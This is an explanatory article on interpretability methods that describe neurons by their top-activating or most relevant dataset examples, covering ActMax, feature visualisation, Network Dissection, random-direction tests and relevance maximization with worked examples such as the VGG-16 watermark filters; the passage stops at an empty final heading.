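# Explaining neurons by the dataset examples that activate them most

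## What it means to explain a neuron by its strongest examples

An artificial neural network is a computer program built from layers of small computing units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before it and passes a number to the next. Training adjusts the weights, which are the strengths of the connections between neurons, until the network as a whole does a task well, such as sorting photographs or predicting the next word of a text. Nobody assigns a meaning to the individual neurons in the middle layers. An engineer can read every weight and still not know why a neuron gives a high number for one photograph and zero for another.

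One of the oldest ways to find out what a neuron does is to look at the inputs that activate it most. A researcher runs a large collection of photographs or texts through the network, records how strongly the neuron activates on each, and looks at the few with the highest activations. If they all show airplanes, the neuron probably has something to do with airplanes. The method's difficulties all come from the uncertainty of that inference.

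### Neurons, channels and activations

A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. In their course notes *Neuron Interpretation*, Feucht and Bau (2024) calculate one by hand. The previous layer supplies the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the neuron's weights are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. Multiplying each value by its weight and adding the results gives 0.666. The activation function then leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the activation is 0.666. A second neuron in the same toy layer has the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its sum for the same values is about −3, so its activation is zero.

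Many image networks are convolutional, meaning that a filter (a small grid of weights) slides across the picture and computes an activation at every position. The resulting map of activations is called a channel. Feucht and Bau note that researchers disagree about the vocabulary, and some use "neuron" only for a single position in the map. Work on interpreting neurons more commonly uses the word for any part of a network that gives a number for each input. In a convolutional network, that usually means the entire channel, reduced to one number by, for example, taking its largest value.

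VGG-16 is a much-studied network of this kind, with 13 convolutional layers. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined a version that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as airfields and ski resorts. Its last convolutional layer has 512 channels, and channel 150 responds to airplanes, although no label in the training data named airplanes as objects. They tested this on a different image collection by counting a picture as an airplane whenever the channel's peak activation exceeded 23.4. This crude rule distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

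Language models also have neurons. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, has 458,752 of the kind researchers usually study, 14,336 in each of 32 layers, according to *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024). The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each neuron gives one activation per token. In this model, the activation is the product of two weighted sums, one of which first goes through an activation function, so it can be strongly negative or strongly positive. Choi and colleagues therefore keep two lists of examples for each neuron, one for each extreme. One neuron's lists concerned opposite coasts of the United States. The negative list contained texts about Portland, Puget Sound and a town in Washington State, and the positive list contained mentions of the eastern Sierra and east coast beers, and a time stamp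 from the -0500 time zone.

### The procedure in four steps

The method is the same for both networks:

1. Choose a probe dataset, the collection of inputs to search.
2. Run every sample through the network and record one number per sample for the neuron.
3. Sort the samples by that number, in descending order.
4. Show the first *k* of them. These are the neuron's reference samples.

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, put this into symbols. Let $\mathcal{X}_d$ be a probe dataset of $n$ samples and $\mathcal{T}(x)$ the number recorded for sample $x$. Sorting produces the ranked list

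$$\mathcal{X}^{\star} = \{x_1^{\star}, \dots, x_n^{\star}\} = \underset{x \in \mathcal{X}_d}{\operatorname{argsort}^{\text{desc}}}\ \mathcal{T}(x),$$

and the top-*k* set is its beginning:

$$\mathcal{X}_k^{\star} = \{x_1^{\star}, \dots, x_k^{\star}\} \subseteq \mathcal{X}^{\star}, \qquad k \le n.$$

$\mathcal{T}$ is usually some form of the activation, but Achtibat and colleagues propose ranking examples by relevance, which is how much the neuron contributes to a particular output of the network.

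The first two steps involve choices that shape the result. A ranking can only return excerpts from the probe dataset. Because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a chat model that first learned from web pages, Choi and colleagues searched both a large public collection of chatbot conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text, cut into excerpts of at most 95 tokens. They scored each excerpt by the neuron's highest activation on any single token. An excerpt can therefore reach the top of the list because of one word, and a reader who doesn't know which word it was may badly misjudge what the neuron responds to. So they marked the tokens with high activations before giving the excerpts to a language model for description.

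There is no agreed value of *k*. Bau and colleagues illustrate their channels with five images each, while Choi and colleagues give their describing model 10 to 20 excerpts. *Circuit Insights* (2025) mentions earlier work in which using more than 5 to 10 samples brought little improvement. It also describes a method that stores the top 1,000 samples and draws 15 from them at random, which gives a broader picture but leaves out some of the strongest examples.

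Step four produces a handful of pictures or sentences, and somebody still has to say what they have in common. *Network Dissection* (2017), an early attempt to label neurons automatically, criticised visualisations for reducing a network to "images which themselves must be interpreted". That interpretation can be wrong even when the samples look uniform. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) describes a neuron that activates on patches of grass near animals but not on grass without animals. Somebody who saw only its strongest images could reasonably answer "grass", "animals" or "pasture". Nothing at the top of the ranking would rule out "grass", because the pictures of empty lawns that refute it rank much lower.

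Even so, the procedure is very popular, because nobody has to label the probe dataset or decide beforehand which concepts to look for. Methods that test a network for a list of known concepts need labelled data, as Achtibat and colleagues point out, and they can find only what is on the list. Ranking also doesn't change the network. It works wherever a researcher can read the activations, on time series and tables as well as on images and text, and a single pass over the data covers every neuron. *Exploring Llama-3-8B MLP Neurons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lets readers browse such text snippets for a whole language model; one neuron in it responds to mentions of derivatives. Neuronpedia, a public platform for looking inside open models, had more than 50 million searchable learned features and other vectors in 2026, and the page for each one shows its strongest activations as standard.

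### Finding real inputs and making artificial ones

There is another way to get an input that excites a neuron, which is to build one. It goes back to Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, a technical report from the University of Montreal. They began with the ranking of real samples, on the reasoning that a pattern which drives a unit to its maximum "could be a good first-order representation" of what the unit does. They saw two problems with it. One has to choose how many samples to keep and work out what these share, and perhaps only a part of each input is responsible for the high activation. They then observed that nothing confines the search to an existing dataset. If $h_{ij}(\theta, x)$ is the activation of unit $i$ in layer $j$, with the trained weights $\theta$ held fixed, one can look among all possible inputs for

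$$x^{*} = \underset{x \ \text{s.t.}\ \|x\| = \rho}{\arg\max}\ h_{ij}(\theta, x).$$

The condition $\|x\| = \rho$ fixes the overall size of the input. Without it, the search could often raise the activation just by scaling the image up.

They started from random pixels, computed the gradient (the direction of change in the pixels that raises the activation fastest), took a small step that way, rescaled the image and repeated until the activation stopped growing. On networks trained with handwritten digits and with small patches of natural photographs, they ran this search from nine random starting points per unit. To their surprise, most of the runs arrived at roughly the same pattern. They called the technique "activation maximization", often shortened to ActMax. Researchers now also use the name for ranking real samples, so readers have to check which method a paper means.

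Ranking dataset examples and synthesising images fail in different ways. If every airplane in the probe dataset appears against the sky, ranking cannot distinguish a neuron for airplanes from a neuron for airplanes against sky. An image grown from noise should contain sky only if sky itself raises the activation. *Feature Visualization* (2017), which did much to popularise synthetic images, argues for them mainly on the grounds that optimisation separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies the causes. But the same article shows that an unconstrained search tends to produce noise and fine repetitive patterns that occur in no real photograph yet strongly activate the network. Researchers suppress these patterns with extra constraints, several of which *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) had introduced. Tighter constraints make the image look more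 natural, but they can also bring back more of the misleading correlations in real data.

Real samples are also more varied than synthetic images, and people find them easier to interpret, according to user studies that Achtibat and colleagues cite. It may be best to use one to check the other. *Feature Visualization* describes a neuron whose synthetic image had eyes and downward curves, as if it responded to the tops of dogs' heads. When more synthetic images were made to differ from one another, some had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron responded to fur instead. Real images that activated the neuron supported this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

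### Neurons with several meanings, and the alternative to neurons

A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated concepts, such as animal faces and car bodies. Its reference samples may be a confusing mixture of these concepts. But if one concept activates the neuron more strongly than the others, it may fill all *k* places, and the samples will look consistent.

Many researchers now study sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons, mainly because some neurons are polysemantic. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a large set of learned components, only a few of which may be active at a time, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains. Each component, or feature, corresponds to a direction in the layer's activations, and researchers hope it stands for a single concept. A feature gives a number for each input, as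 a neuron does, so the same four steps apply.

It has become less clear whether the switch from neurons to sparse autoencoder features was necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced how a language model makes verbs agree with their subjects. They found that about 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of it, a set as compact as the one they obtained with sparse autoencoder features. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared neurons with transcoder features, close relatives of sparse autoencoder features that imitate what a layer computes. Neurons were about as interpretable when the test used only the strongest activations, but noticeably less so when it used samples from the full range. A top-*k* list can therefore suggest that a neuron has one clear meaning when its weaker activations,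 which are far more numerous, have several.

### What a neuron responds to, and what happened with one input

Reference samples support a global explanation, which is a statement about the neuron across all inputs, for example that it responds to fur. A local explanation concerns a single input, such as why the network called a particular photograph a dog. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses this distinction to classify the field and counts descriptions of neurons as global. Neither kind of explanation can be inferred from the other.

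Knowing that the fur neuron responds to fur in general does not tell us what role it plays when the model processes a new photograph of a dog. The neuron may not activate at all. It may activate moderately, at a level that none of the reference samples illustrates. Choi and colleagues found that some behaviours of their language model depended on activations well below the top of the range, where their descriptions might not hold. The neuron may also activate strongly while later layers make little use of its activation.

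A single photograph does not show what the neuron responds to either. The picture contains a dog, fur, a collar, a lawn and a good deal of brown, and any of these could explain the high activation. The usual tool for explaining a single prediction is a heat map of the pixels that mattered most, which helps locate the relevant property but does not identify it. Achtibat and colleagues describe a network that estimates people's ages from their faces. For a small child, a young adult and someone over 60, the heat map highlighted the same region around the eyes. They could not suggest what differed until they looked up reference samples for the neurons involved. These pointed to large irises in the child, more visible white of the eye in the young adult, and heavy wrinkles in the oldest.

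## Ranking images by activation: the first studies of image networks

Ranking images by activation became a standard tool soon after convolutional networks became the dominant method in image recognition. In 2012 a network now known as AlexNet set a record on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, with an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 26.1% for the runner-up. Hardly anyone could explain why it did so well. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus complained that without an explanation, the search for better models was reduced to trial and error. Their paper and one from a group at Berkeley, which both appeared that November, ranked real images by how strongly they activated units deep inside networks modelled on AlexNet.

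### Top regions and top patches

*Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues at Berkeley, 2013) introduced R-CNN, a system that finds objects in photographs. It cuts about 2,000 candidate regions out of a picture, runs each one through a convolutional network and classifies the object, if any, that the region contains. To find out what the network had learned, Girshick and colleagues treated one unit at a time as an object detector. They computed its activation on about 10 million regions from held-out photographs, sorted the regions by activation, removed overlapping ones and displayed the highest-ranked. The main text shows 16 regions for each of six units, and an appendix shows 24 for each of 20 units.

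The units came from the last convolutional layer, which has 256 channels with 36 positions each. Girshick and colleagues ranked regions for a single position in a single channel, so each region had exactly one activation. Some units matched a concept, such as people or text. Others responded to red blobs, reflections on shiny surfaces or triangular structures with windows. One had both dog faces and arrays of dots among its top regions. A dog's eyes and nose are dark spots on a lighter background, so this unit may respond to one pattern rather than two concepts, but 16 regions are not enough to tell. Girshick and colleagues concluded that the network combines a small number of units tuned to object classes with a representation of shape, texture, colour and material that is distributed across many units.

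Zeiler and Fergus took a random selection of channels in each layer and showed the nine patches from ImageNet's validation images that activated each channel most strongly. Beside each patch they placed a reconstruction of the pattern that activated the channel, which they made by setting all other activations in the layer to zero and running the remaining one backwards through the network to the pixels. The second layer responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects in varying poses, such as keyboards and dogs.

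The reconstructions sometimes changed the interpretation of a channel. For one channel in the fifth layer, the nine patches seemed to have little in common, because the objects in the foreground were all different. The reconstructions showed that the channel responded to the grass behind them. Zeiler and Fergus checked the technique by sliding a grey square across test photographs. When the square covered the part that appeared in the reconstruction, the channel's activation dropped sharply. Pictures of AlexNet's first two layers also revealed gaps and artefacts, so Zeiler and Fergus changed the size and spacing of the first filters, which improved accuracy.

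### Choices that change the ranking

Achtibat and colleagues describe two usual ways to reduce a channel's map of activations to one number per image. If $z_i(x)$ is the activation at position $i$ for image $x$, the score is either the sum over all positions or the largest single value:

$$\mathcal{T}_{\text{sum}}(x) = \sum_i z_i(x), \qquad \mathcal{T}_{\text{max}}(x) = \max_i z_i(x).$$

Take a channel with four positions and two images:

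| Image | Activations | Maximum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 0, 0, 0 | 9 | 9 |
| B | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 16 |

The maximum ranks image A first and the sum ranks image B first. If the channel responds to dots, A might show a single bold dot and B a piece of spotted cloth. The sum therefore favours images that contain the concept in many places, while the maximum favours images with one strong match, which may be so small that a viewer overlooks it. Negative activations also reduce the sum. An image with the activations 9, −3, −3 and −3 ties with A under the maximum, but its sum is zero. Researchers who don't want this cancellation set negative values to zero before adding.

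Cropping is meant to help the viewer see what in an image activated the unit. Each unit in a convolutional network responds only to a limited window of the image, called its receptive field. In the R-CNN network this window is 195 by 195 pixels and the whole input is 227 by 227, so cropping removes very little for a unit near the centre. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, found that the part of the window that affects the activation is much smaller. They took the top images for a unit, placed a small patch over each one at about 5,000 positions, and recorded how much the activation changed. In a network trained to recognise scenes, the region that affected a unit in the last convolutional layer was on average about 72 pixels wide, roughly a seventh of the area of the theoretical window, which was again 195 pixels wide. A tighter crop removes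 much of the irrelevant background, but it can't separate things that occur within the same small region.

Near-duplicates were a serious problem for Girshick and colleagues because their 10 million regions came from fewer than 5,000 photographs. Dozens of slightly shifted boxes around one dog's face could have filled all 16 places. They used non-maximum suppression, which goes down the ranking and drops any region that overlaps too much with a higher-ranked one in the same photograph. Regions from two separate photographs of the same dog could still both appear.

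The number of samples also affects what a viewer can conclude. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues used 60 images per unit, far more than the earlier studies. They asked crowd workers to name the common theme and mark the images that did not fit it. They defined a unit's precision as the share of its images that fit the theme. About 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%.

Even when nearly all of a unit's 60 strongest images show the same thing, they can be a poor guide to how it responds to the rest of the dataset. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, examined a unit in AlexNet with Monarch butterflies in 59 of its 60 strongest images. Those 59 were fewer than 5% of the dataset's 1,241 Monarch images, and 72 Monarchs did not activate the unit at all. When Gale and colleagues chose the threshold that best separated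 Monarchs from everything else, more than 99% of the images above it were not Monarchs. Only about one image in 580 showed a Monarch, so even a good detector would produce many false alarms, but "Monarch detector" is still a bad label for this unit. Gale and colleagues think it responds to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other categories.

The images that activate a network most also depend on the dataset searched. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues ran about 200,000 images, half centred on objects and half showing scenes, through two networks of the same design. One had learned to classify objects from ImageNet and the other to classify scenes. For each layer they collected the 100 images with the highest average activation. The networks differed little in an early layer, where 55 of the object network's top images came from the object-centred half, compared with 47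 of the scene network's. In the last hidden layer the numbers were 78 and 24. A search through scenes alone would have missed most of the images that activated the object network's last hidden layer most strongly. Language models have the same problem. In a later case, neurons in the language model BERT had different top sentences in different datasets.

### The objection from random directions

All these studies assumed that single units are the right thing to look at. In December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues questioned that assumption in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Three of the seven authors, Dumitru Erhan, Ian Goodfellow and Rob Fergus, had written earlier papers of the kind they now criticised.

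Write $\phi(x)$ for the list of all activations in a layer. To rank images for unit $i$ is to look for

$$x' = \underset{x \in \mathcal{I}}{\arg\max}\ \langle \phi(x), e_i \rangle,$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ is a set of held-out images and $e_i$ is a list of weights with a one in place $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The angle brackets mean that each activation is multiplied by its weight and the results are added, so here they just return the activation of unit $i$. Szegedy and colleagues replaced $e_i$ with a list of random weights $v$:

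$$x' = \underset{x \in \mathcal{I}}{\arg\max}\ \langle \phi(x), v \rangle.$$

The new score is a weighted sum of all the units' activations, with random weights. It corresponds to a random direction in the space of activations, whereas each unit corresponds to one of the axes.

Szegedy and colleagues first compared single units with random directions in activation space on a network that recognizes handwritten digits. The top images for one unit shared a round stroke at the bottom, and the top images for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. When they repeated the comparison with AlexNet and photographs, the top images for random directions again looked as meaningful as those for units. They concluded that the meaning is in the space of activations as a whole rather than in the individual units.

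The paper's evidence for this was thin. It shows a few rows of images and leaves readers to judge by eye whether they are coherent, without measuring coherence or counting how many directions looked coherent. But the objection is serious, because if almost any direction yields a consistent-looking set of top images, a consistent set is not good evidence that a particular unit stands for a concept.

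A mixture of channels can produce a coherent list of top images. Suppose one channel responds only to lamps and another only to grass, so that a lamp gives the activations (6, 0) and a patch of grass gives (0, 6). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new scores, the sum of the activations and the grass activation minus the lamp activation, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$. The sum is about 4.2 for both lamps and grass, so its top images would mix the two. The difference is about 4.2 for grass and −4.2 for lamps, so its top images would all show grass, and a viewer could not tell from them that the score also depends on lamps.

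### Network Dissection and the rotation test

*Network Dissection* measured what Szegedy and colleagues had judged by eye. It used Broden, a dataset that combines several existing collections and labels 1,197 concepts (colours, materials, textures, parts, objects and scenes). Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, so a researcher can check whether a channel is active on a lamp itself or just somewhere in a picture that contains one.

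For each channel $u$, the method finds the activation level that only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset exceed. It enlarges each activation map to the size of the labelled image and marks the pixels above that level. Call the marked area $M_u(x)$ and the area labelled with concept $c$ $L_c(x)$. The score is the intersection over union, or IoU, which is the area the two have in common divided by the area they cover together, added up over the dataset:

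$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_u(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_u(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

A channel counts as a detector for a concept if the score exceeds 0.04, and it is labelled with its best-scoring concept. This standard is lenient. If the marked area and the labelled area each contain 1,000 pixels, an overlap of 80 pixels is enough, since 80/1,920 is about 0.042. The threshold is low partly because the marked area is so small that a concept covering 5% of the pixels cannot score much above 0.1, even if every marked pixel is correct. Other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. Human raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer but only 37% in the first, where Broden's colours and textures often did not describe what the channels responded to.

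*Network Dissection* used a random rotation to test whether interpretable concepts lie in most directions, as Szegedy and colleagues had suggested, or whether training aligns them with individual units. The rotation $Q$ was applied to the activations of the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, so each of the 256 new scores was a mixture of all the old ones. The number of detectors should stay about the same if concepts lie in most directions, and fall if training aligns them with units. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Partial rotations caused smaller drops, which grew with the size of the rotation.

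The rotation destroys no information. If $f(x)$ is the layer's output and $g$ is the rest of the network, then $g'(r) = g(Q^{T}r)$, which first undoes the rotation, gives the same output from $r = Qf(x)$ as $g$ gives from $f(x)$. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended version of the study, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) also retrained the upper layers from scratch and reached 51.7% accuracy with rotated activations and 51.9% without rotation. They repeated the full rotation ten times on networks trained with scenes and with ImageNet, and the number of detectors dropped in both.

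The extended study also helps to explain what Szegedy and colleagues had seen. For most concepts, the best single unit matched the concept better than the best rotated direction did, both in its top images and in its score. For heads, however, the top images of a rotated direction looked highly consistent, and only its score over the whole dataset showed that it matched the concept less well. *Feature Visualization*, published the same year, reported from experience that random directions often seemed interpretable, though less often than single neurons.

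So single units are better than random directions, at least in the networks tested and for the concepts in Broden. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) argues that they are still not the best directions available, partly because several neurons often represent a concept together and neurons can be polysemantic. The advantage of units also depends on how the network was trained. With batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, AlexNet's accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%, but the number of detectors fell considerably. *Network Dissection* suggests that the rescaling makes it easier for training to rotate the axes.

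A channel that responds to something Broden has no name for gets a low score, however consistent its behaviour. It can also get the wrong name if a similar concept matches closely enough. People described one channel as responding to windows, but the method labelled it "chequered". Researchers have since extended the labels to concepts joined by "and", "or" and "and not". The number of combinations is huge, and the usual search shortcuts often miss the best one. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) found that 10–40% of earlier explanations were not optimal when concepts overlapped.

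Gale and colleagues object to the word "detector" here as well. They took the units with the highest bus scores in three networks and found that, for every unit, fewer than 75% of the 60 ImageNet images that activated it most were labelled as buses. The comparison is a little unfair, because ImageNet gives each photograph only one label, so a bus in the background of a photograph labelled as something else counts as an error. But it shows that a unit can pass the overlap test and still be too unreliable for determining whether a photograph contains a bus.

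Neither the overlap score nor the ranking measures whether the network uses a unit's activation to produce its output. In one of Zeiler and Fergus's test photographs, the most active channel in the fifth layer responded to the lettering on a car, but the classifier's output depended most on the wheel.

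## Ranking images by relevance: the VGG-16 watermark filters

Achtibat and colleagues rank images by relevance instead of activation to account for how the network uses a neuron. They proposed this method, relevance maximization (RelMax), as a complement to ActMax in a 2022 preprint that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2023.

### Dividing an output among the neurons

RelMax needs a number for how much a neuron contributed to a particular output. Achtibat and colleagues compute it with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a 2015 method. LRP starts with one output of the network, such as its score for "dog", and works backwards. It divides the score among the neurons of the layer below, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons that fed into it, and continues down to the pixels.

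The division uses numbers from the forward pass. Write $a_i$ for the activation of neuron $i$, $w_{ij}$ for its weight to neuron $j$, $z_{ij}$ for its contribution to that neuron's sum and $\sigma$ for the activation function:

$$z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}, \qquad z_j = \sum_i z_{ij}, \qquad a_j = \sigma(z_j).$$

On the way back, neuron $j$ has some relevance $R_j$, and neuron $i$ receives the fraction of it that matches its part in the sum:

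$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j.$$

Neuron $i$ usually feeds many neurons, so its relevance is the total of what they send back, $R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$. The activation function passes relevance through unchanged. Since the fractions for each neuron $j$ add up to one, no relevance disappears between layers:

$$\sum_i R_i = \sum_j \sum_i \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j = \sum_j R_j.$$

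The relevances in each layer therefore add up to the starting score. This is exact only if the neurons have no bias, a constant that some networks add to $z_j$ and that receives part of the relevance.

Suppose neuron $j$ receives the activations of two neurons with the weights 1 and −1, and turns negative sums into zero. On one photograph the two activations are 3 and 1, so $z_j = 2$. If $R_j$ is also 2, the first neuron receives a relevance of $\tfrac{3}{2} \times 2 = 3$ and the second receives −1, which means it counted against the output. On another photograph the activations are 8 and 9. The sum is −1, so neuron $j$ outputs zero and has no relevance to pass back. ActMax would still rank the second photograph higher for either neuron, because it activates both far more strongly. Achtibat and colleagues use a similar two-neuron case to explain why a high activation need not come with high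 relevance.

### From relevance to a ranking

A channel has a relevance at every position, so RelMax has a sum and a maximum form, like ActMax:

$$\mathcal{T}^{\text{rel}}_{\text{sum}}(x) = \sum_i R_i(x \mid \theta), \qquad \mathcal{T}^{\text{rel}}_{\text{max}}(x) = \max_i R_i(x \mid \theta).$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the conditions of the calculation, most importantly the output LRP starts from. The rest of the procedure is the same as for ActMax.

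The effect is easiest to see in a last linear layer without bias, where each class score is a weighted sum of activations. If LRP starts from the score $y_c$ of class $c$, neuron $i$ gets

$$R_i = \frac{a_i w_{ic}}{y_c}\, y_c = a_i w_{ic},$$

which is just its activation times its weight. Take one neuron and two photographs, each scored for the class it shows:

| Photograph | Activation | Weight to its class | Relevance |
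|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 10 | −0.2 | −2 |
| Dog | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |

ActMax puts the car first and RelMax puts the dog first. The neuron responds more strongly to the car, but that response lowers the score for "car".

The rankings disagree here only because the class changes from one photograph to the next. If we calculate the relevance for "dog" in both, the car photograph scores 5 and the dog photograph 2, so the car is first again. For any single class with a positive weight, the two rankings must agree in this layer, because multiplying every activation by the same positive number keeps their order, while a negative weight reverses it. In layers further from the output, the rankings can differ even for a single class, because the multiplier also depends on the image: a neuron closer to the output may be active for one image and inactive for another.

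A reference set depends on the class that the researcher chooses. Achtibat and colleagues usually calculate relevance for each image's correct label, which mixes classes. They can also fix one class and calculate relevance for it in every image, whatever the image shows. This needs no labelled images, because the class is one of the network's own outputs. They tried it on filter 457, a channel in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. The mixed set contained all sorts of objects, many of them red. They then made separate sets for the three classes to which the filter contributed most on average: strawberry, ambulance and hen. These sets showed the common element much more clearly, with red berries, red stripes on the ambulances, and the hens' red combs and wattles. Another filter's mixed set was even more confusing, but separate sets for thimbles, chain mail and limpkins (speckled wading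 birds) all showed a regular pattern of dots.

### The watermark on the safe

The paper's best-known example starts with a photograph of a safe. A version of VGG-16 with batch normalisation classified the safe correctly, but the LRP heatmap highlighted a horizontal band across the middle of the picture, where there was a watermark. Achtibat and colleagues searched one of the later convolutional layers for the filters that contributed most within that band. The top six were filters 203, 361, 483, 454, 414 and 486.

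Judging by the images that activated them most, these filters appeared to detect white strokes. The images for filter 361 included spider webs and whiskers, and nothing in any of the six sets suggested watermarks. But the most relevant images for filter 361, those where it contributed most to a correct classification, mostly showed written characters.

That led Achtibat and colleagues to search in the other direction. They ranked the classes by the relevance of filter 361 and looked at the images behind the ranking. Pictures of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers had similar watermarks, often so faint that a person would easily miss them. Heatmaps confirmed that the filter's relevance came from the lettering. Apparently the network had learned that a watermark is weak evidence for several kinds of product. Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed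 to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner.

Deleting the filter would be a crude remedy because it also helped the network recognise pumas by their whiskers and spider webs by their threads. Achtibat and colleagues therefore suggest a correction that applies only to the affected classes.

Achtibat and colleagues also tested how much the safe's classification depended on the watermark. They set the 20 filters with the most relevance in the watermark region to zero, one after another, and recorded the network's confidence in its four top classes. The filters helped, but the network could recognise the safe without them. They take this to confirm that the network works properly on safes without watermarks. A single photograph is weak evidence for that, although it does show that a group of filters can be highly relevant without being necessary.

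The same test gave a different result for a photograph of a man standing in water, which the network classified as "swimming trunks". The most relevant filters responded to skin, hair and water rather than to the trunks. When Achtibat and colleagues switched off the filters for bare skin, the network's confidence dropped quickly.

In a third case, Achtibat and colleagues added the suspicious concept instead of removing it. Many photographs in a collection of skin lesions contain colourful plasters, and in a VGG-16 trained to diagnose the lesions, filter 248 of the last convolutional layer was highly relevant for the plasters. They took the activations at the position of a plaster in one photograph and blended them into the network's activations for 160 photographs without plasters. On average, the score for a harmless mole rose more than any other, and in some cases the diagnosis changed.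 Replacing the plaster with plain skin in 25 other photographs lowered that score. The network clearly uses plasters as evidence, but because the blending experiment copied all the channels at that position, it cannot show how much filter 248 contributes on its own.

### Four filters that respond to buttons

Activation can also make different filters look interchangeable. Achtibat and colleagues grouped the filters in VGG-16's last convolutional layer by the cosine similarity of their activation maps, which is 1 if two maps have the same pattern and 0 if they share no active positions. They compared each pair of filters on the reference samples of both. The filters in one group responded to keys, buttons, dials and roof shingles. Someone who saw only the activations might reasonably merge them into a single "button" concept.

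They then calculated the relevance of four filters from the group for a photograph of a remote control and one of a laptop, each time for the correct class:

| Filter | Most relevant images | For "remote control" | For "laptop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 94 | Round buttons and dials | Positive | Negative |
| 357 | Keyboard layouts | Negative | Positive |
| 446 | Round and angular buttons | About zero | Zero or slightly negative |

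All four filters were active on the buttons in both pictures. Round buttons counted for the remote control and against the laptop, and keyboard layouts did the opposite. Filter 446 hardly mattered to either decision but was highly relevant for typewriter keyboards, which often have round keys in a keyboard layout. The network seems to use small differences between the filters to distinguish devices that all have buttons. A ranking by activation could not have shown this, because a filter that counts against a class can be just as active as one that counts for it.

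### How much the two rankings differ

Achtibat and colleagues compared the rankings more systematically in the supplement to their paper. In one channel of a ResNet, another common type of image network, they averaged the activation and the relevance at each position over many images. The correlation between the two was only 0.111, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. For a single, strongly activating neuron, the correlation across images was 0.547. Relevance clearly depends on activation, but activation alone predicts it poorly.

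They also measured the overlap between the ActMax and RelMax sets for the convolutional layers of VGG-16, using 8 and 32 images per filter. Even with the sum form, which made the sets more similar, the average overlap was less than 0.3, where 1 would mean identical sets. In the early layers, low overlap is little evidence that the sets show different concepts. Nearly every photograph contains a match for a red-stripe filter, for example, so both sets can show red stripes without sharing any pictures. The low overlap is more informative in the later layers, whose concepts are rarer.

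For some filters, the two rankings differ in substance. Filter 350, in the second-to-last convolutional layer, responded most strongly to brightly coloured cars and to vegetables with a coarse pattern. Eight of the ten classes with the highest average activation were vehicles, and the other two were bananas and artichokes. The top three classes by relevance were alligator, limousine and crocodile. Achtibat and colleagues concluded that the network uses the filter mainly for grey colour and scaly texture, and that the bright cars and the artichokes "overshoot" the useful range. The filter ranked second in its layer for the most relevant image, an alligator, with 5.1% of the total relevance (ignoring signs). It ranked 27th for the most activating image, an ambulance, with 0.8%. RelMax did not make the filter less polysemantic, since its reference samples mixed reptiles with limousines, while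 those of ActMax mixed cars with vegetables.

The most convincing comparison is between two colour filters in the first layer of a network that classifies birds, because their weights are easy to interpret. Channels 38 and 55 both activate most strongly on green images, so the top of the activation ranking suggests that they detect the same colour. RelMax found green images for channel 38 but yellow ones for channel 55. Both channels add green light, but channel 38 subtracts red and channel 55 subtracts blue. Screens make yellow by mixing red and green, and the red suppresses channel 38 but hardly affects channel 55.

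RelMax sets also changed less when Achtibat and colleagues switched between sum and maximum. For channel 323, in the last convolutional layer, three of the four combinations returned maritime scenes, while ActMax with the maximum returned mostly the legs of long-haired dogs. For channel 126, in the layer before, three combinations returned bow ties and neckties, while ActMax with the sum returned round orange shapes. Achtibat and colleagues call the odd sets misleading, partly because they don't fit the classes for which the channels are most relevant. That reasoning is somewhat circular, since it uses relevance to decide whether relevance gives the better samples. The dog legs produced the highest activations in channel 323, and a full description of what it responds to would have to include them. The stability of RelMax doesn't prove that it is accurate either, since both of its forms choose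 from a smaller pool that leaves out every image in which the channel did not help.

### What relevance can get wrong

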